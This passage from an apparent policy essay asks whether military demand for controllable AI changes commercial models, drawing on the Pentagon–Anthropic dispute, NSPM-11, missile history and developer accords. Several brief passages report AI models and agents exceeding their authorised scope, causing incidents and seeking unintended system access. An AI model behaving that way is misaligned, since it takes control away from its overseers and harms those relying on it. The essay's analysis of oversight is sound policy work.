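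The one-year exceptions cover needs such as urgent operations and testing. They limit the harm the rule could do to the armed forces, because a unit that depends on an offending company's model can keep using it while looking for a replacement.

The table compares a developer's powers under the Claude Gov arrangement with its powers under the Pentagon's January clause and NSPM-11.

| Developer's power | Claude Gov before the dispute | January clause and NSPM-11 |
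|---|---|---|
| Forbid a lawful use by contract | Yes, including the two uses later in dispute | No |
| Train a model to refuse tasks | Yes, before delivery | Unclear |
| See how the military uses the model | No | Not addressed |
| Shut down a deployed copy | No | Agencies must ensure that it can't |
| Replace a faulty version | Only after Pentagon testing and approval | Only with the government's knowledge and approval |
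| Decline to sell a later model | Yes | Yes, though Hegseth has threatened compulsion |

A state can thus demand controllability while reducing the developer's power to restrict, update or withdraw a model. NSPM-11's definition requires the ability to monitor and correct a system, and the government can insist on holding that ability alone. Sole government control may be the right choice in battle, but it slows repairs. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected version, but the faulty version will keep running until officials stop it or approve the replacement. NSPM-11 sets no deadline for either.

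### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Under his January instruction, any company that has since signed a Pentagon contract for AI services should have accepted the "any lawful use" clause. That would include Google, OpenAI and xAI if they signed new contracts or amended their old ones.

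OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was an angry rival, so his remark is weak evidence of what the layer does. Judge Lin's order does not describe the layer, and it gives no contract wording on human control from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

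The "any lawful use" clause does not itself require human control. A supplier that accepts it without further conditions relies on the government's own rules, chiefly the directive on autonomous weapons. That directive bans no type of weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Once the Pentagon's reviewers have approved a fully autonomous weapon, the supplier's contract gives it no way to keep its model out of that weapon, even if it objects.

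### The case for the state

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted much of this argument. He said the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the exceptions he sought "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

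That distinction can disappear in practice. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the offer was bad from a commander's point of view, because the mission would depend on someone at Anthropic answering the phone, even if the company intended to approve every request.

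Restrictions from several suppliers would also be hard to manage. An army that used four companies' models might have to train its officers in four sets of prohibitions, each of which could change when the company's management or owners changed. Anthropic, for example, became a publicly traded company in November.

Democratic authority is less reassuring when the law is out of date or the public can't see what the government is doing. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold a billion scattered records of purchases, journeys and online posts. Its analysts could never read them all, but a model might combine them into a file on every citizen. Each step could be legal even though no legislature had considered the result. NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance would not cover this if each step were legal.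 The privacy group EPIC says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

### The case for the developer

A developer may have seen its model fail in ways that its customers haven't seen. That is a good reason to warn them, but it isn't enough to justify a prohibition, because the Pentagon could listen to the warning, run its own tests and decide for itself. The case for a prohibition is that officials under pressure may not listen. The Pentagon said in its January strategy that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", and in cases of urgent need its deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. A contractual limit would still apply after such a waiver.

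Developers might also prevent misuse by refusing to take part in it, but this works badly when the customer has other suppliers. If each of four suppliers had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing some use, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6 per cent. Refusal is more effective if one company's model is much better than the rest, or if the dispute alerts legislators. The Senate committee's defence bill proposed limits on autonomous killing and spying, which Bloomberg Tax attributed in its headline to "Anthropic fears".

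A developer's power to refuse can also serve bad ends. A company that can block surveillance of citizens could also block a lawful operation because it would upset an important foreign customer, and the public might never learn why.

The harm a refusal does depends largely on its timing. If a developer states its limits before a sale, the army can look for another supplier, but if the developer imposes them during a battle, some of the army's people may die. The state's claim to sole control is therefore strongest for systems already in use, while the developer has a better claim to set terms beforehand. Anthropic mostly respected this division, since it had no way to switch Claude off and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trained refusals are harder to classify, because a developer builds them in before the sale but they take effect during use. Full disclosure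 and joint testing would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

Congress could make private restrictions less important by deciding which uses to forbid. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, so no company would have to risk its business to uphold the limit. The Senate committee's bill only partly does this, because its rule on lethal force uses the word "appropriate" without defining it.

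## Does controllability decide which AI systems are adopted?

Developers have a commercial reason to make AI controllable only if controllability helps them sell it. Optimists tend to argue that users reject systems they can't control and that control features speed up approval. Sceptics reply that these features slow systems down or make them perform worse. All of these claims could be true of different systems, or even of the same one, so each needs its own evidence.

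### A missile that officers did not want to fire

In 1982 the US Navy began fielding the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) calls the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The missile could fly several hundred miles to where Soviet ships might be, search a wide area for their radar signatures, and attack a ship autonomously. The Navy retired it in 1994 without having fired it in combat.

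When Scharre asked what had gone wrong with the missile, Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on it, called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target, which kept moving after launch. A missile flying 250 miles at 500 miles an hour would take half an hour, and in that time a target ship travelling at 35 miles an hour could reach any point in a circle of about 960 square miles. At twice the range, the circle would be four times as large. The missile could search the circle, but it couldn't reliably tell a Soviet warship from a merchant ship in the same area.

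That risk might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in a smaller conflict officers were unlikely to get approval to fire. McGrath also worried about wasting an expensive missile if no target was there. The feature he most wanted in a future missile was a datalink, so the crew could send it updates in flight. He said that with one, confidence in using the weapon "would dramatically increase".

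This is probably the clearest case of users rejecting a weapon they could not control, but there are other explanations for its short time in service. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk, the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away. If so, a datalink would have helped little, because the crew would have had nothing useful to send. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by 1991, so the one war in which officers might have accepted the risk was no longer a prospect.

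The land-attack version of the Tomahawk helps separate these explanations. Crews could not retarget the early models in flight either, yet American forces launched 297 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. Planners had chosen the targets beforehand, and most were fixed sites such as buildings and power stations. Officers therefore accepted a missile they could not call back as long as they knew what it would hit. When the target moves, either a datalink or a better sensor can supply that knowledge.

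The Navy has since brought back an anti-ship Tomahawk, which has a two-way datalink, a radio-frequency seeker and an infrared imaging sensor, according to Janes. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers* reports that the missile reached early operational capability in the third quarter of 2025. Janes assesses that American forces probably first used it in combat against Iran in 2026. Its return doesn't show that the datalink was decisive, because the sensors also improved and the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) lists in-flight target updates as something earlier Tomahawks could already do.

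### What ground controllers and officers say

In 2017 Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider published a study of the American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground. These controllers and observers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire, according to the summary in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. War on the Rocks reported that the researchers used "trust" to mean willingness to use an uncrewed aircraft for a mission and "confidence" to mean belief that it could do the job.

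Human pilots were flying those drones by remote control, so this doesn't show that troops reject machines nobody controls. The troops wanted pilots with "skin in the game", and a better abort button would not have met that complaint because the remote pilot would still have been safely far away.

The finding is also disputed. A reply in War on the Rocks, drawing on experience with drone crews, argued that the respondents had worked too little with drones and that controllers who knew the crews came to trust them. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) likewise predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

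Whoever is right, the distrust did not prevent adoption. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, noted that drones had become an accepted tool of American military policy over the previous 15 years. People under fire usually don't choose what the military buys.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, has tested the effect of human control more directly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports his October 2023 survey experiment on officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five. The experiment randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including precision, casualties and the degree of human control. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses,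 producing more than 800 ratings.

The table shows how much some of these features changed trust, after Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Change in the AI system | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of mixed human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 to +0.10 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.04 to +0.05 |
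| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |

Losing human control lowered officers' trust in a system by about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. The effect is statistically solid but modest, and the effect of civilian deaths was more than three times as large. Fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59 on the rescaled measure, above its midpoint, so the typical officer trusted them slightly. If the effects add together, raising precision from moderate to maximum would more than make up for moving from mixed control to full autonomy. Greater precision would probably compensate less for strikes, because officers were particularly wary of systems that were both lethal and fully autonomous. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

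The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with mixed control, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. It didn't matter to them whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that fear of a rival automating first wasn't shaping their views.

The officers were a convenience sample rating hypothetical systems. Their ratings had no consequences, whereas refusing a weapon in a war might lead to deaths. The survey also predates today's models. A month later, Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. If they still hold these attitudes after their first years of service, the armed forces may become less demanding customers.

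*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how a system's autonomy affects Americans' support for it, their trust in it, and the blame they assign for civilian deaths. Lushenko cites the paper in support of his finding that the effect of autonomy depends on what the system is for.

None of these ratings measures adoption, and another of his experiments suggests that trust may be a poor guide to it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) randomly assigned war-college officers to five groups. Four read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and the fifth was a baseline. Compared with the baseline, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under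 human oversight. But officers supported adopting battlefield AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to embrace such systems because they expect speed to win wars. In a possible precedent, the Navy bought the anti-ship Tomahawk missile and kept it in the fleet for 12 years, although at least some of the officers who were supposed to fire it did not want to. Lack of control might therefore reduce how often a system is used long before it reduces sales.

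### Does human control speed up approval?

In the United States, certain defensive weapons that an operator can stop are exempt from senior review, so control clearly speeds approval in this case. The exemption's effect on adoption is unclear, because designers of such weapons might well have included an override anyway.

A weapon may also be easier to accept politically if a human chooses its target. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can fly up to 500 nautical miles, whereas the Harpoon, which the Navy relied on after retiring the anti-ship Tomahawk, can fly only 67. In a video by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a sailor launches the new missile at a particular enemy cruiser that a satellite has found. The missile loses contact on the way, steers around threats by itself, and uses its sensors to pick out the cruiser from several ships, but it can't choose a different target.

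Lockheed's website at first used the word "autonomous" three times to describe this missile. After a critical New York Times article in November 2014, the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places, and later removed that word too. Scharre presumes that the missile itself had not changed. Lockheed apparently believed that a reputation for autonomy would hurt its product, which supports the view that control helps to sell weapons. But rewording a website is much cheaper than redesigning a missile, so a supplier under such pressure may change only the description.

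### Does human control make systems worse?

Approving each action takes time, as Patriot crews and Ukrainian drone pilots found. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people will respond badly when they become bottlenecks in machine-speed systems. They may bundle many decisions together, defer too much to the AI, or change its settings without permission. If this is right, an army that insists on approval at that speed will slow its systems down and still have very little human control. The article offers a forecast rather than a measurement, though a tired officer with 200 requests in the queue could easily behave this way.

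A control feature can also improve performance. Newer land-attack Tomahawks carry a camera and a satellite link, so commanders can inspect a target before the missile strikes. Suppose that each missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, and a commander sends two at each of 100 targets. Without the link, about 70 of the second missiles would go to targets that the first had already destroyed. The link lets the commander divert those missiles to other targets. A modern missile costs a million dollars or more, so the link might pay for itself even if nobody ever used it to prevent a mistake.

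Jamming would remove this advantage, and Scharre notes that jam-resistant links have limited range and bandwidth. Still, an army that buys the link for its military value also gets some human override, even without a rule requiring it.

### When someone else holds the switch

Control can also put buyers off if the supplier has it. The F-35, an American fighter that many European air forces fly or have ordered, depends on software updates and spare parts from the United States. In March 2025, after the United States temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Europeans began to ask whether it could disable their F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that there was a kill switch, but the aircraft would still gradually become less useful if the United States withheld updates and parts.

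Portugal's defence minister said that his country had to consider American unpredictability when choosing a new fighter. Denmark had more reason to worry than most, because President Trump wanted to take Greenland from it, yet in October 2025 it decided to buy 16 more F-35s. Fear of depending on the United States seems to be real but not always decisive. Denmark already flew the F-35, and a second type of fighter would have needed its own training and maintenance.

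The American government has the same worry about its own suppliers, so NSPM-11 bans companies from disabling military AI. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, also attributes "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" to the previous administration and calls for models from several companies. A European defence ministry could adopt the same ban and apply it to American AI companies. An exporter could then lose foreign sales because its system has a remote off switch, even if the switch is considered a safety feature at home.

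### Developers that held back their own models

Some of the strongest commercial evidence comes from developers rather than customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training that year after incidents involving their AI agents.

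These decisions are more persuasive than a survey because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers and a pause gives competitors time to catch up. The decisions also concern more than the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI could presumably stop GPT-6.1 Astra during its own tests, but it needed a model that would keep to its limits without someone stopping it, which is closer to steerability.

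However, the decision shows only what OpenAI was willing to sell, and customers might have bought the model anyway. The company probably had mixed motives. A developer whose agents have recently caused trouble has to consider lawsuits, regulators and its reputation, and those pressures may weaken as people forget the incidents.

A business that buys an AI agent can use only part of it, an option McGrath's crew lacked. An insurer might let an agent read claims and draft letters but require an employee to approve every payment. If the agent proves hard to control, the insurer can keep it but remove its access to the payment system. Lack of control would then limit what the agent does without stopping the purchase, so a count of firms that have bought agents would miss the effect. It would be more useful to ask firms which permissions they withhold from agents, and whether they would grant more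 if they could undo an agent's mistakes.

### Weapons that armies adopted without control

Land mines are an extreme example of users adopting a weapon they cannot control. Once a soldier has buried a mine, nobody can remotely disarm it when the war ends. *Army of None* cites an estimate that more than 110 million mines lay hidden in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. Armies bought them because they were cheap and effective, and the people they killed after the fighting were mostly civilians. A worldwide campaign turned many governments against them and led to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans mines aimed at people but still permits those aimed at tanks and ships.

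Price also matters in more recent cases. An officer with a small number of million-dollar missiles worries about firing one where there is no target, but this worry mostly disappears when the weapon is a cheap drone or one that can return and be used again. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons that are cheap enough to lose, because communications may be impossible in a war over the island. Ukraine's long-range drones seem to be moving in the same direction. But a cheap weapon can still hit a merchant ship by mistake, so a low price answers only half of McGrath's objection.

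Urgency can also put general-purpose AI into service early. In May 2026, according to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. NSPM-11 called for standard ways to test such systems a month later. The Pentagon may well have already run its own tests, but the promise of capable models was evidently enough for it to sign without waiting for a common standard of controllability.

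### When buyers insist

Buyers seem to insist on control before adopting a system when a mistake would hurt them badly and they can manage without it. A captain who sank a neutral merchant ship in peacetime would have caused an international crisis, and he could carry Harpoon missiles instead. OpenAI would have taken much of the blame for whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did outside its authorised scope, and the company had other models to sell.

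Control is only a preference, which a buyer will give up for range, speed or a lower price, if the buyer does not bear most of the harm from lacking control or has no controllable alternative that meets its needs. Armies that laid mines did not bear most of the harm the mines caused. A commander defending Taiwan with jammed radios might have no controllable weapon that could reach the enemy. Denmark worried about who controlled the F-35 but could not easily manage without it.

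A developer has some influence over the second of these. If nobody sells a controllable system that performs nearly as well as an uncontrollable one, a buyer who wants control must either take the uncontrollable one or go without, and in a war will usually take it. Once a good controllable alternative exists, the same buyer can insist on control.

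## Would military requirements change what commercial developers build?

The companies best placed to supply a controllable alternative in general-purpose AI sell mainly to businesses and the public. The third claim in the optimists' chain holds only if a military requirement changes what those companies make for all their customers. That could happen through contract clauses, a model that military and civilian customers share, common tests, state-funded research, defence contractors, or rules for all developers. Several of these routes depend on how much the companies need the military's money.

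### How much the Pentagon's money matters

Under its two-year agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon could order up to $200 million of work but had not promised to spend that much. Even the full amount would have brought Anthropic only about $100 million a year.

Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue for the past 12 months. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before its first public share sale, has firmer figures. The company had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, puts revenue for the 12 months to 30 September at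 about $35 billion.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Basis | $200m ceiling as a share | $100m a year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59bn | Prospectus, via Financial Express | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Year to 30 September 2026 | About $35bn | Prospectus, via Zvi | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65bn | One unnamed source, via Reuters | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The contract is small by any of these measures, and it became smaller relative to Anthropic's revenue as commercial sales grew. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, or 5 per cent each on average, roughly 17 times what the Pentagon would have contributed at full spending. A customer of the Pentagon's size can request features, which Anthropic will probably consider, but it can't dictate how Anthropic trains its models.

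The Pentagon can do more financial damage to a developer than its purchases suggest. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March 2026 that the government's actions could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including hundreds of millions from Pentagon work, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Military Times reported that by September the company was saying the supply chain designation had already cost it billions in lost business. If the figure were $3 billion, it would be 30 times the Pentagon's $100 million a year.

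Anthropic was asking judges to lift the designation, so it had a reason to estimate high. Its revenue grew enormously after the designation, though it might have grown even more otherwise. The company objected on principle and kept the two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted it to drop, despite a threat that could cost it billions. Developers would probably resist a demand for better audit logs much less.

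The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 contains far larger sums, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The Pentagon does not yet have either sum. MeriTalk reports that the administration asked for both through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, and that House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's spending bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

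Most of the drone money would go to drone makers. Many of them have no other large customer, so the Pentagon would have great leverage over them, but their products would bring few military requirements into civilian use. The infrastructure money would mainly buy computers. It is about two and a half times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its early 2026 rate, which is enough to make the government much less dependent on any developer's computers.

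### Clauses in the contract

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), contains an example of an ordinary military clause. The instruction, in force since 8 September, lets Pentagon offices use an AI tool to develop the department's proprietary software only if the supplier guarantees by contract that it won't use government data or prompts to train outside models. Designated officials must also be able to audit and monitor how people use the tool.

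The instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. It treats all AI-generated code as unverified, and development teams remain fully accountable for that code. They must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

A clause like this affects commercial customers if building the required feature into every copy costs the supplier less than maintaining a separate version for the military. Audit logs easily meet that condition. But a bank that lets an AI agent edit its payment software also wants to know what the agent did, so suppliers would probably offer the logs even if the Pentagon had never asked for them. In that case, the clause sets a minimum for any supplier that would otherwise lag behind.

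The rule on human review is more interesting because following it takes engineers' time. Suppose a company makes an inspection drone for power companies and a military version of the same aircraft. Its AI tool proposes 1,000 code changes a week, of which 50 affect safety-critical functions, and each takes an engineer half an hour to review. Reviewing those 50 takes 25 hours a week, whereas reviewing all of them would take 500. If both drones run the same flight software, the power companies benefit from the review without paying extra. But if the company keeps two separate sets of code, it can satisfy the Pentagon and leave the civilian drone's code unreviewed.

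The instruction also has gaps. It exempts Pentagon-funded research and prototype software until that software moves into acquisition or operational use, and offices can request exceptions. It tells offices to consider commercial products before developing their own, which brings the military closer to the civilian market but means the military often takes what that market offers.

The duty to review AI-written changes falls on Pentagon offices and the teams that write software for them. Whether it also covers code inside products the Pentagon buys ready-made is much less clear, which matters a great deal for frontier developers. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned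 that misaligned behaviour there could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. A rule that a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code would be very useful inside such a company, but a clause about the Pentagon's own software probably doesn't apply there.

### One model or two

A developer can meet a military's requirements by changing the base model that all its customers share, or by adapting only the military's copy. Claude Gov was an example of the second approach, and its looser terms show that a military version may have fewer limits as well as more human control.

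Whether a developer builds a separate military version depends largely on cost. Suppose that maintaining one costs $20 million a year, an invented figure. The army wants a model that stops more often to ask for confirmation, but some businesses find this annoying and buy less. A developer with revenue of $35 billion would prefer a separate version if adding the feature to its commercial model would reduce sales by more than about 0.06 per cent. With revenue of $4.59 billion, as in 2025, the threshold would have been about 0.4 per cent. Commercial growth therefore makes an unpopular control feature less likely to spread.

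If businesses want a feature, developers will add it for everyone whether or not the military requires it. Military demand changes the commercial product only through features that businesses care little about either way. There may be quite a few of these. For example, businesses might not pay extra for a way to return to the previous version of a model within minutes, but they would hardly object to having one.

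Separate versions are becoming easier to maintain. If Congress approved the $46 billion for infrastructure, the Pentagon could run and alter many more models on its own machines. It also offers staff other suppliers' models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, through its internal service GenAI.mil, according to *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, a blog post by the hardware vendor Sealevel.

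However, building a separate military version does more to stop features from spreading to commercial models than to stop knowledge from spreading. If engineers working on the military version found a better way to train a model to stay within its instructions, the developer would have little reason not to use it in the commercial model. The main obstacle would be secrecy, if the engineers had made the discovery on a classified network.

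### Common tests and the Orange Book

The Pentagon has tried before to change a commercial industry by publishing tests. In 1983 it issued the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The criteria graded computer systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system made users log in individually, let them control access to their files, and kept an audit log. From B1 upwards, systems also labelled data by classification and prevented a program from copying secret data into an unclassified file, even if the user wanted it to. For A1, the supplier had to use formal mathematical methods to show that the design enforced these rules.

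The Pentagon hoped suppliers would develop secure systems at their own expense, because a good security grade would help them sell to businesses as well as the government. Government testers evaluated systems for free, and a 1987 policy called for C2-level protection on many federal systems by 1992.

Businesses accepted the features in the lower grades, which cost little and were useful to anyone who shared a computer, but few would pay for the higher grades. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's largest computer makers, worked for most of the 1980s on a system meant to meet the A1 grade. It cancelled the project in 1990, before releasing it, largely because it expected too few buyers.

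Evaluations were also slow. By the time Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, Microsoft had already released the next version. The rating applied to a machine with no network connection.

The Orange Book's ideas about how to evaluate security outlasted the market for Orange Book systems, and they spread much further than the most secure systems the Pentagon had wanted the industry to build. Canada and several European countries wrote their own criteria, which six governments then combined with the American ones in the Common Criteria. This became an international standard in 1999, and suppliers still use it to certify products such as smart cards and network equipment.

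If AI follows this pattern, logs, permissions and stop buttons will become common because they are cheap and easy to demonstrate. Strong evidence of steerability, today's equivalent of an A1 rating, will remain rare because it is expensive and most buyers can't tell the difference. That would be bad for the optimists, who need steerability most.

Commercial demand for controllable AI could be stronger than demand for secure computers was in the 1980s, when many businesses lost little from weak security or never learned what they had lost. A company whose AI agent deletes its customer records would find out quickly, and might pay for evidence that the next agent won't do the same.

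To change commercial models, common tests must be available for developers and their customers to read, and must take weeks rather than years, because developers now replace their models every few months. The methods that NSPM-11 ordered for testing national security AI could meet both conditions, but only if officials publish enough of them.

### Ada

The Pentagon's experience with the programming language Ada was less encouraging. In the 1970s, military software was written in more than 450 languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The Pentagon commissioned Ada as a single replacement, made it a standard in 1983, and soon required it for new mission-critical systems. Ada catches many mistakes before a program runs, which is valuable in software that flies an aircraft.

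The Pentagon's mandate to use the Ada programming language worked fairly well inside the military, where the number of languages had fallen to 37 by 1996. But most commercial programmers chose other languages, especially C and C++, so these had more tools, more ready-made code and more people who knew them. Contractors increasingly asked for waivers. In 1996, a National Research Council committee advised the Pentagon to keep the requirement for warfighting software, where Ada had done well, and relax it elsewhere. The Pentagon dropped the mandate altogether in April 1997.

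Ada is still used in civil aircraft, railway signalling and satellites, where, as in the military, a software failure can kill people or destroy something very expensive. It hardly spread to industries without that problem.

The equivalent mistake in AI would be to require a particular technique, such as one approved way of building a controllable model. If commercial developers found a better one, the Pentagon would have to either keep using an outdated method or repeatedly grant waivers. NSPM-11 avoids this by requiring properties and leaving the methods open. For instance, a test that an operator can stop a system within one second would still apply if developers changed everything inside the system. Ada's later history also suggests that military control requirements would spread first to civilian uses such as hospital equipment and power grids, where buyers fear accidents as much as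 the military does.

### Research that the state pays for

Research can spread even when the military buys nothing, because developers can copy published methods at little cost. In the 1970s the US Air Force funded much of the security research that the Orange Book later drew on, and that research influenced computer scientists who never worked on a military system. Rosenblatt's argument for treating alignment as military-grade engineering relies on research spreading this way and on his belief that the methods will improve performance.

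For military research on control to change what commercial developers build, someone has to fund it, the researchers have to be free to publish, and their methods have to work on commercial models without making them much slower or less useful. Funding is in doubt because NSPM-11 gives research on control priority but no budget. A small share of the $46 billion infrastructure request could change that. One per cent would be $460 million, more than twice the ceiling of Anthropic's contract, and academic researchers who study large models are often short of computing power.

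In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, Congress mentions overriding AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls" in its instructions to a Pentagon committee, and asks for a report by 31 January 2027. If the report identifies specific gaps in knowledge and leads to open research grants, it could improve steerability more than many contract clauses would. If the Pentagon classifies the report, most of the people who could fill those gaps won't see it.

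### Pressure through contractors

Military requirements can also reach a developer through customers other than the military. Suppose an aircraft maker designs both a fighter and an airliner, and the Pentagon requires any AI tool used on the fighter to keep a full record of its actions. The company could buy a separate tool for the airliner, but it might prefer to buy the compliant tool for both, partly so that no engineer pastes the fighter's code into the wrong one.

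The dispute with Anthropic tested how much pressure the Pentagon can apply through this channel. Fortune (2026) reported in March that most legal experts thought the law did not support the full boycott by contractors that Hegseth wanted. Judge Lin later struck it down. Anthropic maintained that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On that narrower reading, the aircraft maker can use Claude for the airliner but not for the fighter.

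A narrow rule can still have wide effects if customers are cautious. Rao's forecast of multi-billion losses allowed for the possibility that some customers would take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection, however the litigation ends.

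This route can spread control only if the Pentagon uses it for that purpose. In the largest test so far, the Pentagon used it to punish a developer for imposing limits. Other companies may have learned that the military values a supplier's compliance more than its caution.

The Pentagon can also change suppliers fairly quickly. In June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). That makes its threat to leave more believable. But if it divides its spending among several companies, each has less reason to redesign a model for it.

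### Rules for every developer

A general law would not depend on the military's leverage over developers, because it would also bind those that sell nothing to the military. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, but the control rules in the Senate defence bill would apply only to the Pentagon. For now, the United States relies mainly on voluntary arrangements.

One of these lets the government examine advanced models before their release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If government testers found that a new model sometimes ignored an order to stop, the developer could fix it before release. These reviews are a promising way to improve the shared base model if the testers look for such failures.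 Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because the government kept its review framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further into how developers run their own companies. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of checks:

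- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord covers the developer's models in general, so its benefits would reach civilian customers directly. It also addresses unintended access, which has more to do with steerability than an abort button does, because the issue is what a model does when nobody has told it to stop.

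The accord's weakness is enforcement. It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government appointed no common auditor and chose no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also avoid one with a reputation for finding faults.

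The signatories have at least accepted deadlines. At a 3 December meeting, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. It will soon be clear whether they have met these deadlines, but a company can hire an auditor on time and still give it very little access.

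This accord should not be credited to military demand. The White House worried about the security risks of models that can hack, but that is different from the armed forces wanting to command their own AI. If the signatories' models become easier to control, much of the credit will probably belong to the public alarm that followed the summer's incidents with AI agents.

### Would developers build in control anyway?

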